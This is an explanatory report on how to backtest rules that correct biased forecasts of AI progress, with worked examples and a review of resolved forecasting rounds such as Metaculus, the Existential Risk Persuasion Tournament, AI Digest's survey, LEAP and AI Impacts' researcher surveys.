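# Backtesting bias-correction rules on resolved AI forecasting questions

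## What does it mean to backtest a correction to AI forecasts?

Backtesting means testing a forecasting method on past events, using only information that was available at the time. Here the method is a correction rule, a fixed procedure that adjusts forecasts based on errors on earlier questions. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so a rule that raises their later forecasts might make them more accurate. Nobody appears to have published a full test of such a rule on AI forecasts.

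One missed forecast shows why a correction is appealing. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included a question on the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. OpenAI's model took two exam sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, and Google DeepMind announced its own result days later. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

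One possible correction is to raise all of these people's AI forecasts. It assumes, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims, that researchers persistently underestimate how quickly AI breakthroughs will come. The forecasting textbook section *3.3 Residual diagnostics* recommends adding *m* to every forecast when past errors average *m*.

The olympiad result alone cannot establish a habit of underestimation, because events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 cases. The tournament's participants also did not underestimate technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they were too optimistic about climate technology: the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

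### Who makes the forecasts, and how questions resolve

A forecasting platform is a website that publishes questions about future events, collects probabilities from the public and scores them. Metaculus, for example, combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a tournament, participants answer a common set of questions and are ranked by accuracy, often for prizes. An expert survey collects answers from people chosen for their knowledge of a field, regardless of their forecasting record, and the answers are usually not scored. Any of these can produce a forecast round, which is a set of forecasts collected from one group of people over one period.

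The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community began sponsoring in 2011. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams each year. They kept their lead the following year, which suggests skill more than luck. However, they earned this record in a tournament where most questions concerned geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes. The olympiad question concerned a technology and took about three years to settle.

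A question is resolved when someone has settled its answer under its stated criteria. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. They can also declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if one of its assumptions fails. Metaculus does not score these questions, and a backtest has to drop them too. Resolvable questions matter even more in AI because nobody can yet check a forecaster's record on artificial general intelligence itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

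Forecasters answer a binary (yes-or-no) question with a single probability. They answer a numerical question, such as what the top score on a test of AI ability will be, with a probability distribution over possible values, and a date question with a distribution over possible dates.

The same milestone can appear in more than one of these forms. *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* was a binary question with a deadline of 1 January 2026 on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. The tournament had posed a date question. A forecaster's answer to a date question also gives a probability of "yes" for any deadline, which is the share of their distribution before that deadline. Wording matters as much as form. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) concerns the same olympiad but only open-source AI, so a gold medal for a closed model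 would not settle it.

### Measuring a miss

The simplest measure is the signed error, the outcome minus the forecast. This is the standard convention in statistics, and *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* uses it too. For a binary question, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the superforecasters' signed error on the olympiad was 1 − 0.023 = +0.977. If no AI had won gold, it would have been −0.023. Forecasts of unlikely events normally produce many small negative errors and an occasional large positive one, so only the average over many questions shows whether the probabilities were too low.

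For AI forecasts, it helps to define the error so that a positive value always means faster progress than forecast. For dates, this means subtracting the actual date from the forecast date, because faster progress means an earlier date. For example, Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) concerned the olympiad in informatics. The median of the community forecast was 28 November 2025 and the question resolved to 3 February 2025, so the signed error is +298 days.

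A second measure, the outcome percentile, uses the whole distribution. It is the point in a forecaster's probability distribution at which the true answer fell, again counted so that values near 100 mean the forecaster underestimated progress. In the informatics question, the middle half of the community's distribution ran from 1 March 2025 to 17 December 2026. The true date came before that range, so the outcome percentile was above 75. For the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had put a 2.3% chance on a result by the time one occurred, which gives an outcome percentile of 100 − 2.3 = 97.7. If a forecaster's distributions are well calibrated, outcome percentiles over many questions spread evenly between 0 and 100.

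The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the superforecasters' 2.3% has log-odds of ln(0.023/0.977) = −3.75. A correction that adds a constant to the log-odds is called a shift. A shift of +1 turns 2.3% into 6.0% and 50% into 73%, and no shift can take a probability below 0% or above 100%. Benchmark scores in per cent can be converted to log-odds in the same way.

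A correction based on one surprise would be drastic. Raising a forecast of 2.3% to 50% takes a shift of +3.75 in log-odds, and the same shift would raise a forecast of 20% to 91%.

### Bias, noise and overconfidence

Bias is error that tends to go in one direction. If three forecasts are too low by 12, 9 and 11 points, adding about 11 points to each would remove most of the error. Noise is error with no consistent direction. Errors of +15, −14 and −1 average zero, so there is no bias to correct, but the forecasts are still poor. The Economics Network gives examples of forecasts whose errors cancel in this way. Overconfidence means that a forecast distribution is too narrow, wherever its centre is. For example, the truth might fall outside an overconfident forecaster's 90% range on four questions in ten.

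The percentile of each outcome within its forecast distribution helps distinguish these causes. Percentiles shift towards 100 when forecasters underestimate progress, and cluster near both 0 and 100 when forecasters are overconfident but unbiased. Noise can also cause clustering at both ends if forecasters don't widen their distributions to allow for it. A handful of questions will rarely be enough to separate the causes.

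Noise, shared bias and overconfidence need different corrections. Averaging many people's forecasts reduces noise but leaves a shared bias in place, as *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) explains. Metaculus likewise says that individual biases in a crowd balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". *Partial Information Framework* (2015) therefore proposes removing the bias before combining the forecasts. Correcting overconfidence means widening distributions or moving probabilities closer to 50%.

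The wrong correction can make forecasts worse. In the geopolitical tournament, the Good Judgment Project adjusted its averaged forecasts on the log-odds scale, pushing them away from 50% and towards 0 or 100%. Tetlock and colleagues credit this step with a 35% boost over plain averaging. It corrects forecasts that are too close to 50%, but on the olympiad question it would have moved the superforecasters' forecast the wrong way. For example, doubling the log-odds would have lowered their forecast from 2.3% to 0.06%.

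Published papers do not always follow these distinctions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts with the answers to resolved binary questions and found average errors of +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini. The paper subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so a positive error means that the model overestimated the probability of events on average. It also reports overconfidence in the middle of the range, where events that a model put at about 50% happened less than half the time. In this report's terms that is also bias, because 50% is the least confident forecast possible on a binary question and the models' error was to overestimate the chance of "yes".

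A better score does not show which fault a procedure fixed. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained a language model to forecast under several reward formulas and divided each gain in accuracy into contributions from bias, noise and information (the part of a forecast that tracks the outcome). One version had the largest gain from reduced bias, and another had the largest gain from added information. Two versions lost some of their gains to extra noise.

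### A backtest in five steps

Suppose a panel forecasts the top AI score, in per cent, on six benchmarks, A to F. All the numbers are invented. The panel forecasts A, B and C in January 2023, and those questions resolve on 31 December 2023. It forecasts D, E and F in February 2024, and those questions resolve at the end of that year.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Corrected forecast | Error after correction |
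|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 58 | +18 | 50 | +8 |
| B | 55 | 61 | +6 | 65 | −4 |
| C | 30 | 36 | +6 | 40 | −4 |
| D | 50 | 64 | +14 | 60 | +4 |
| E | 62 | 57 | −5 | 72 | −15 |
| F | 70 | 70 | 0 | 80 | −10 |

The first step is to collect the forecasts for every resolved question in the round, with the date of each forecast and the outcome. The date matters because a community prediction changes from month to month. The dull questions need to be included because people tend to remember the ones forecasters missed, such as the olympiad, and a rule built from only those would overcorrect.

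The next step is to set a cut-off date, here 31 January 2024, that divides the questions into training questions, used to build the rule, and held-out questions, used to judge it. The training questions must have resolved before the cut-off, and the panel must have made its held-out forecasts after it. A question that resolved after the cut-off can't be used for training, even if its forecasts are older. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews 38 questions that participants forecast between June and October 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. A rule that draws on all 38 could not have existed before the last of them resolved, so a fair test of it needs forecasts made after that point. Testing it on forecasts from 2023 would be leakage, which means that the rule uses information that was unavailable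 when people made the held-out forecasts.

The third step is to estimate the correction. The errors on A, B and C average (18 + 6 + 6)/3 = +10, so the rule is to add 10 points. Points keep the arithmetic simple, but adding 10 to a score of 95 would give an impossible 105. Using log-odds avoids this problem.

The fourth step applies the rule unchanged to D, E and F, so the forecasts of 50, 62 and 70 become 60, 72 and 80. If someone looks at the outcomes and then reduces the correction to 5 points, the held-out questions become training questions. Hyndman writes in *Forecasting in R* that the test set must not be used in any aspect of calculating the forecasts.

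The last step is to compare the average squared error of the original and corrected forecasts, where lower is better. For D, E and F, the average is 73.7 for the original forecasts and 113.7 for the corrected ones, so the rule made the forecasts worse. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends fixing the criteria in advance, testing against reasonable alternatives, and testing in the situations where people will use the method. The first alternative to any correction is to leave the forecasts alone, which is the comparison made here.

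### Why a correction always looks good on its own questions

On the training questions A, B and C, the same rule reduces the average error from +10 to zero and the average squared error from 132 to 32. Neither result is evidence that the rule works, because both follow from how it was built. If *m* is the average training error, adding *m* to every forecast subtracts *m* from every error, so the new average error is always *m* − *m* = 0. The average squared error always falls by *m*², here 10² = 100. These improvements are the same whether *m* reflects a lasting bias or luck in the training questions. The textbook section *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore evaluates methods on data that were not used to fit them.

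The correction is not guaranteed to improve the score on held-out questions. If it adds *c* and the original held-out errors average *h*, the average squared error changes by *c*² − 2*ch*. A positive correction therefore helps only when *h* is larger than half of *c*. In the example, *c* is 10 and *h* is +3, so the average squared error rises by 100 − 60 = 40. The panel still underestimated progress in 2024 on average, but the correction made the score worse because the average underestimate had shrunk to less than half its former size.

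The extreme case would be a rule built on the olympiad question alone. The rule would add the average training error, +0.977, to every forecast. This would raise the superforecasters' 0.023 to exactly 1, fitting that question perfectly, but it would also raise any other forecast above 0.023 to a probability greater than 1.

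## Which AI forecasts have resolved, and which way did they miss?

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on some kinds of question and overestimated it on others. They have more often underestimated than overestimated scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that developers use to test AI models. Recent forecasts of AI companies' revenue were far too low. In one large tournament, forecasts of computing hardware and of the number of research papers were too high.

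The table lists the rounds that could supply questions for a backtest. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed people it reached through its newsletter and social media. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys machine learning researchers every few years.

| Round | Forecasters | Date of forecasts | Resolved AI questions | Time to resolution | Direction of the miss |
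|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, all AI questions up to July 2021 | Platform users | Up to 2021 | 64 | Median of 77 days for yes-or-no questions | Weak signs of overestimation |
| Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy | 25 to 100 people per question | Commissioned in 2019 | 69 of 111 by June 2023 | 6 months to over 6 years | None overall; benchmarks underestimated, hardware and paper counts overestimated |
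| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | June to October 2022 | 4 main AI results, among 38 of 172 questions on all subjects | 2 to 3 years | Underestimation |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 421 respondents | November 2024 to January 2025 | 10 of 11 | About a year | Benchmarks mixed, revenue underestimated, public concern overestimated |
| LEAP | Experts, superforecasters, the public | Since June 2025 | Few; most are still open | Months to decades | Underestimation so far |
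| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 352 researchers | 2016 | 10 or 11 of 32 milestones reached by 2023 | Up to 6.5 years | About right |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | About 740 researchers | Summer 2022 | 9 of 32 milestones reached by 2023 | Under a year | Underestimation |

### Metaculus

By July 2021, 64 of Metaculus' AI questions had resolved in a way that showed which direction the forecasts missed. Of these, 41 were yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. A quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answers became obvious, the community's forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen. Only 11 did, so the average signed error was (11 − 17.5)/41 = −0.16. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the probability of 11 or fewer happening would have been about 2.5%.

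This is weak evidence that forecasters expected too much. The outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, so an extreme count is more likely than the 2.5% estimate. A count of 11 or fewer also had a 25% chance under the community's more cautious forecasts, at the 25th percentile. Some developments failed to happen for mundane reasons, such as apparently nobody having tried the task.

Another 16 questions asked for a number, and their forecasts were overconfident. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. Eight outcomes were on the fast side of the forecast and eight on the slow side, as you would expect from unbiased forecasts. The remaining seven questions asked for a date. Six resolved earlier than forecast, but a date question resolves only when the event happens, so the count leaves out late events that still haven't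 happened.

Two other sets of Metaculus results show that the community's forecasts contained information, but not which way they missed. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament that Metaculus ran with the AI Index, a project that tracks AI, from December 2018 to December 2019. Of the 100 questions, those that had resolved by then had an average community Brier score of 0.146. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. It doesn't show the direction of the errors because squaring removes their sign. In 2023, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus reviewed 64 binary AI questions and 88 numerical or date questions. The community scored 0.207 on the binary questions, and on the others it did clearly better than a forecast that gave every value equal probability.

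A cash-prize tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 gives better evidence of which way forecasts missed. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The outcome percentiles for those 69 were spread evenly between 0 and 100, so there was no sign of overall bias. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing hardware and publication counts. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that margin.

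A rule that corrected forecasts by the average error over all 69 questions would therefore have changed almost nothing, leaving the benchmark forecasts too low and the hardware forecasts too high.

Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI. One hardware measure was the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The biggest misses on hardware came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably due to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The number of new papers in a six-month window can depend on when conferences fall. The underestimation of benchmarks is more relevant to a correction for AI progress, but it rests on only part of the 69 questions. A smaller, earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no sign of bias, but its 34 resolved questions were too few to divide by subject.

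### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The 38 resolved questions, out of 172, range from bioweapons to renewable energy. Four AI results stand out. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of reading comprehension questions. The fourth is the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

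| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four questions, superforecasters by more. The experts gave the QuALITY outcome a 43.5% probability, which is hardly a miss. A backtest would also need the resolved questions on other indicators of AI progress.

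The size of the miss depends on when people forecast. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, with its final stage, around October. In July, Google's Minerva model raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters' first-stage forecasts for 2024 did not account for this, and their 95th percentile was only 55%. They later raised their forecasts. A backtest that used the first-stage forecasts would find a much larger bias than one that used the final-stage forecasts.

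Accounts also differ on which date the MATH and MMLU forecasts were for. Steinhardt writes that participants forecast scores for 2024 and 2030 only. The Forecasting Research Institute says all 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Both can be true if the forecasts were for 2024 and the institute resolved the questions in the following months. Its climate technology results are also for 2024. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50.

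The MATH figures don't fully agree either. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% for the start of 2025. Steinhardt reports that the 95th percentile for the tournament's AI experts was 95%, which would imply only about a 5% chance of a score that high, far below the institute's 21.4%. The sources may have combined the individual forecasts differently or used different rules about which scores count. Calculating outcome percentiles from this round requires the individual distributions, because the published summaries give such different answers.

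The institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either. There was weak evidence that the group's median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms benefited from the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which are easy for them to predict.

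### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. All its questions were about the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, analysed the results. The respondents were far from typical. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less of it.

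| Question | Value when surveyed | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a score of 1 matches the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
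| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points |

The respondents predicted benchmark results well. Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. For the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the average signed error is +6.6 points, most of which comes from Cybench. The average error was +5.0 points before Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

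Some of the error came from outdated information. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. A correction learned from this question would partly correct for the outdated starting value, so it would make forecasts less accurate in a later round in which forecasters had current figures.

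FrontierMath shows this problem even more clearly. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect because it combined people who had seen the news with people who hadn't. A backtest that split respondents by date would therefore produce an upward correction from the earlier group and a downward correction from the later one.

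The largest miss was on annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a full year), which was 1.9 times the forecast. The starting value was again too low, because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated value explains at most about $3 billion of the $14.4 billion error. The rest came from faster growth than respondents expected, as revenue rose about 4.8-fold in 2025.

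AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models under its safety framework. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three happened, so the average signed error was +0.48. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from the framework, so the question about it could not be resolved.

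Respondents could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. The average over the seven numerical questions is 77%, so the survey shows little sign of general overconfidence, unlike Metaculus' early numerical questions.

The median can hide differences among individuals. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue. Adding several points to every benchmark forecast would have improved the median forecast on Cybench but made forecasts like hers worse. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the survey's next round covers 2026, so its questions resolve at the end of that year.

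### The expert panel

LEAP is the most promising source of new held-out questions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts for the panel, along with superforecasters and members of the public, and the same panel answers questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. However, most of LEAP's AI forecasts are for the end of 2026 or later. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared several of these forecasts with the latest figures.

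One of these forecasts has resolved, and it was too low. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The other comparisons are provisional. On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

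In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, while Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025.

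The gap between the two scores is probably due to the small number of problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the 33% score came from a set of 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving eight would give 53%, so Todd's figure would fit a later or better run on a set of the same size, though he doesn't say which model or problems it refers to. The two scores are compatible anyway, because the institute treats 33% as the minimum at which the question can resolve. The expert forecast of 14%, which corresponds to about two problems, was clearly too low, but the size of the miss in percentage points depends on a few problems.

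The evidence on METR's time horizon is somewhat unclear. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the time a skilled human needs for software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, experts forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

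Todd describes the forecast as already met, which is true of the public's forecast of 3 hours. The new value was still below the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Those medians may well turn out to be too low, since more than seven months remained, but the question hasn't resolved, so it can't yet be counted as a positive error. Some panellists answered after METR published the new value, and a backtest would have to separate them from those who answered earlier.

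All these 2026 questions concern a best score or a revenue figure at the end of the year. A best score can only rise, so a forecast is certain to be too low once the actual score passes it, but one that looks too high can't be confirmed as wrong until the end of the year. Using only the forecasts already known to be wrong would therefore exaggerate the bias toward low forecasts. The full set from each survey wave will be usable from January 2027.

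Some LEAP questions will never be usable for backtesting. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the institute had reported answers to one question about future scenarios as probabilities, although it had not asked respondents for them. The institute changed the wording of its report.

### The researcher surveys

AI Impacts' surveys have the longest time spans of these rounds, and their scores range from excellent to terrible. In 2016, 352 machine learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a person or writing a good high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with events up to 2023 and called the result "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than forecast and six later.

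A strict reading of his table shows even less sign of underestimation, with eight milestones late and six early. Three of the late ones came half a year to a year after their median dates, and the other five had not arrived although their dates had passed.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the same survey in February 2023. It estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the milestones by then and judged that AI had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. The organisation then moved all the forecasts in time to see whether the score would improve:

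| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

This is close to a test of a correction rule, except that it uses the same questions throughout. A correction normally has an advantage when it is scored on the questions used to choose it, yet none of these four helped. The scores are coarse because the method rounded most forecasts down to the nearest of 10%, 50% or 90%. Even so, this round gave no grounds for a rule that makes later forecasts faster.

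AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 using the same wording, with about 740 researchers, 45 of whom had taken part before. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

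Part of the contrast comes from when Alexander did the scoring. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so in 2023 no milestone could yet be late. AI had also reached three of the nine milestones before the survey took place, including poker in 2019. Those three don't test foresight, although they show how little some respondents knew about recent progress. The forecasts for the five ChatGPT milestones were still wrong, but one product caused all five misses.

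Alexander suggests that many researchers name a similar waiting time no matter when someone asks. Between the two surveys, the median forecast date moved back by three years, although six years had passed. A forecast that an essay-writing AI is seven years away would be right in 2016, but nearly the same answer in 2022 would be far too slow. On this account, the good result of 2016 was partly luck, and the bias depends on how close a technology is when the researchers answer.

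The results also depend on how each milestone is judged. AI Impacts had asked when a task would be "feasible" for a well-funded laboratory, which is hard to check from outside. Rethink Priorities and Alexander disagreed about whether AI had written a good enough high school essay by early 2023. After readers' comments, Rethink Priorities changed its verdict on two milestones, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining moves in a game, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. In his tables, Alexander counts speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved for the 2016 survey but not for the 2022 one. Counting them as achieved for both would raise the number of early milestones in the 2022 survey from nine to eleven.

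The form of a question can change the forecast even when the meaning stays the same. Researchers in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song within ten years. When AI Impacts asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. If AI manages it in time, the second answer will be a much larger underestimate than the first.

A more recent survey may contain an even larger miss. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years, and a backtest can't count the question as resolved until then.

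### Differences by subject and by forecaster

Even among technical milestones, the direction of the miss depends on the subject. Rethink Priorities judged that, compared with the 2016 forecasts, AI had moved faster in text generation and coding and slower in game playing and robotics. The 2022 researchers also did poorly at predicting which tasks would come first. Alexander puts the correlation between the forecast and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, and moving every date forward by the same amount would not improve it.

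Forecasters sometimes overestimate benchmark scores too. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* resolved at 69.6% for June 2023, against a community median of 76.3%. The result fell just below the middle half of the community's distribution. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated SWE-bench Verified. But the 2022 tournament's participants underestimated 2024 scores on some benchmarks, including MATH.

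Forecasts of AI's effect on the world also missed in both directions. The same respondents forecast barely half of the actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. A rule that treated both as signs of faster AI adoption and raised both forecasts would have improved the revenue forecast and worsened the one for public concern.

Who makes the forecast matters at least as much. AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Several months later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most of LEAP's panellists forecast even less. A correction learned from LEAP's forecasts would have made the AI Digest respondents' forecasts on the same benchmark less accurate. Todd found that AI company leaders, however, were slightly too optimistic, and progress has so far been slower than in AI 2027, a scenario of very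 rapid progress.

A rule specific to one group and one kind of question would avoid mixing these errors, but it would be based on very little data. The 2022 tournament has four prominent AI results, and AI Digest's survey has five benchmarks and one question on revenue.

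## What forms can a correction rule take?

A correction rule can move a forecast up or down, change how much uncertainty it expresses, or mix it with another forecast. Each type assumes a different error and has one or more parameters to estimate from past questions.

Suppose a panel forecasts the top score on a benchmark a year from now. The panel's median is 40%, its 10th percentile is 21%, and its 90th percentile is 63%. The best score today is 24%. In the table, L(x) is the log-odds of x, and the last column applies each rule to the 40% forecast. The settings are only illustrations.

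| Rule | Formula | Quantities to estimate | Error it assumes | Effect on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | L(new) = L(old) + s | 1 | The same underestimate everywhere, in log-odds | 47% if s = 0.27 |
| Pace factor | L(new) = L(start) + k × (L(old) − L(start)) | 1 | Expected progress too slow by the same proportion | 44% if k = 1.2 |
| Percentile remapping | New median = stated percentile u | 1 or more | Outcomes centre on the same percentile each time | 55% if u = 80 |
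| Widening | L(new) = L(median) + w × (L(old) − L(median)) | 1 | Right centre, but too narrow a range | Still 40%; the range becomes 14% to 73% if w = 1.5 |
| Slope and intercept | L(new) = a + b × L(old) | 2 | Probabilities too cautious or too extreme, and too low or too high overall | A 40% probability becomes 42% if a = 0.27 and b = 1.5 |
| Blending | L(new) = w × L(old) + (1 − w) × L(trend) | 1, plus those in the trend | Forecast and trend have partly different errors | 50% if w = 0.5 and the trend gives 60% |
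| Separate corrections | L(new) = L(old) + s for that type of question | 1 per type | A different bias for each type | 47% if the benchmark shift is 0.27 |

### Percentage points and log-odds

The most obvious rule adds the average past error, in percentage points, to each new forecast. On the four benchmarks in AI Digest's survey that use percentages, the average error was +6.6 points, so the rule would turn 40% into 46.6% and 95% into an impossible 101.6%. Capping the result at 100% would turn forecasts of 94% and 99% into the same forecast of a perfect score.

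Adding the same number of percentage points also removes a larger fraction of the predicted unsolved problems when the forecast is already high. Raising a forecast from 40% to 46.6% reduces the predicted share of unsolved problems from 60% to 53.4%, or by about a ninth. Raising it from 92% to 98.6% reduces that share from 8% to 1.4%, or by more than four-fifths.

A shift in log-odds avoids both problems. Converting the survey's median forecasts and results to log-odds gives errors of −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, +1.03 for Cybench, +0.57 for OSWorld and +0.03 for FrontierMath, an average of +0.27. Adding 0.27 to a forecast's log-odds multiplies its odds by 1.31, which turns 40% into 46.6% and 95% into 96.1%. The two rules give the same result to one decimal place at 40%, so a test that used only forecasts near the middle of the scale could not show which rule is better.

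Forecasts of 0% and 100% are a problem because their log-odds are infinite. All 166 geopolitical questions in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) had at least one forecast of each. A common remedy is to replace 100% with a number such as 99.9%. The choice of number matters, because 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9 and 99.99% has log-odds of 9.2.

A benchmark's true ceiling can also be below 100%, because some of its problems are faulty. Epoch AI cites analyses that suggest an error rate of 5% to 10% for SWE-bench Verified. If the highest achievable score is 90%, the natural scale is ln(x/(90 − x)), with x in per cent. The error on SWE-bench Verified then changes from −0.55 to −1.60. This lowers the average over the four benchmarks from +0.27 to +0.01, so the assumed ceiling of a single benchmark can remove almost the whole correction.

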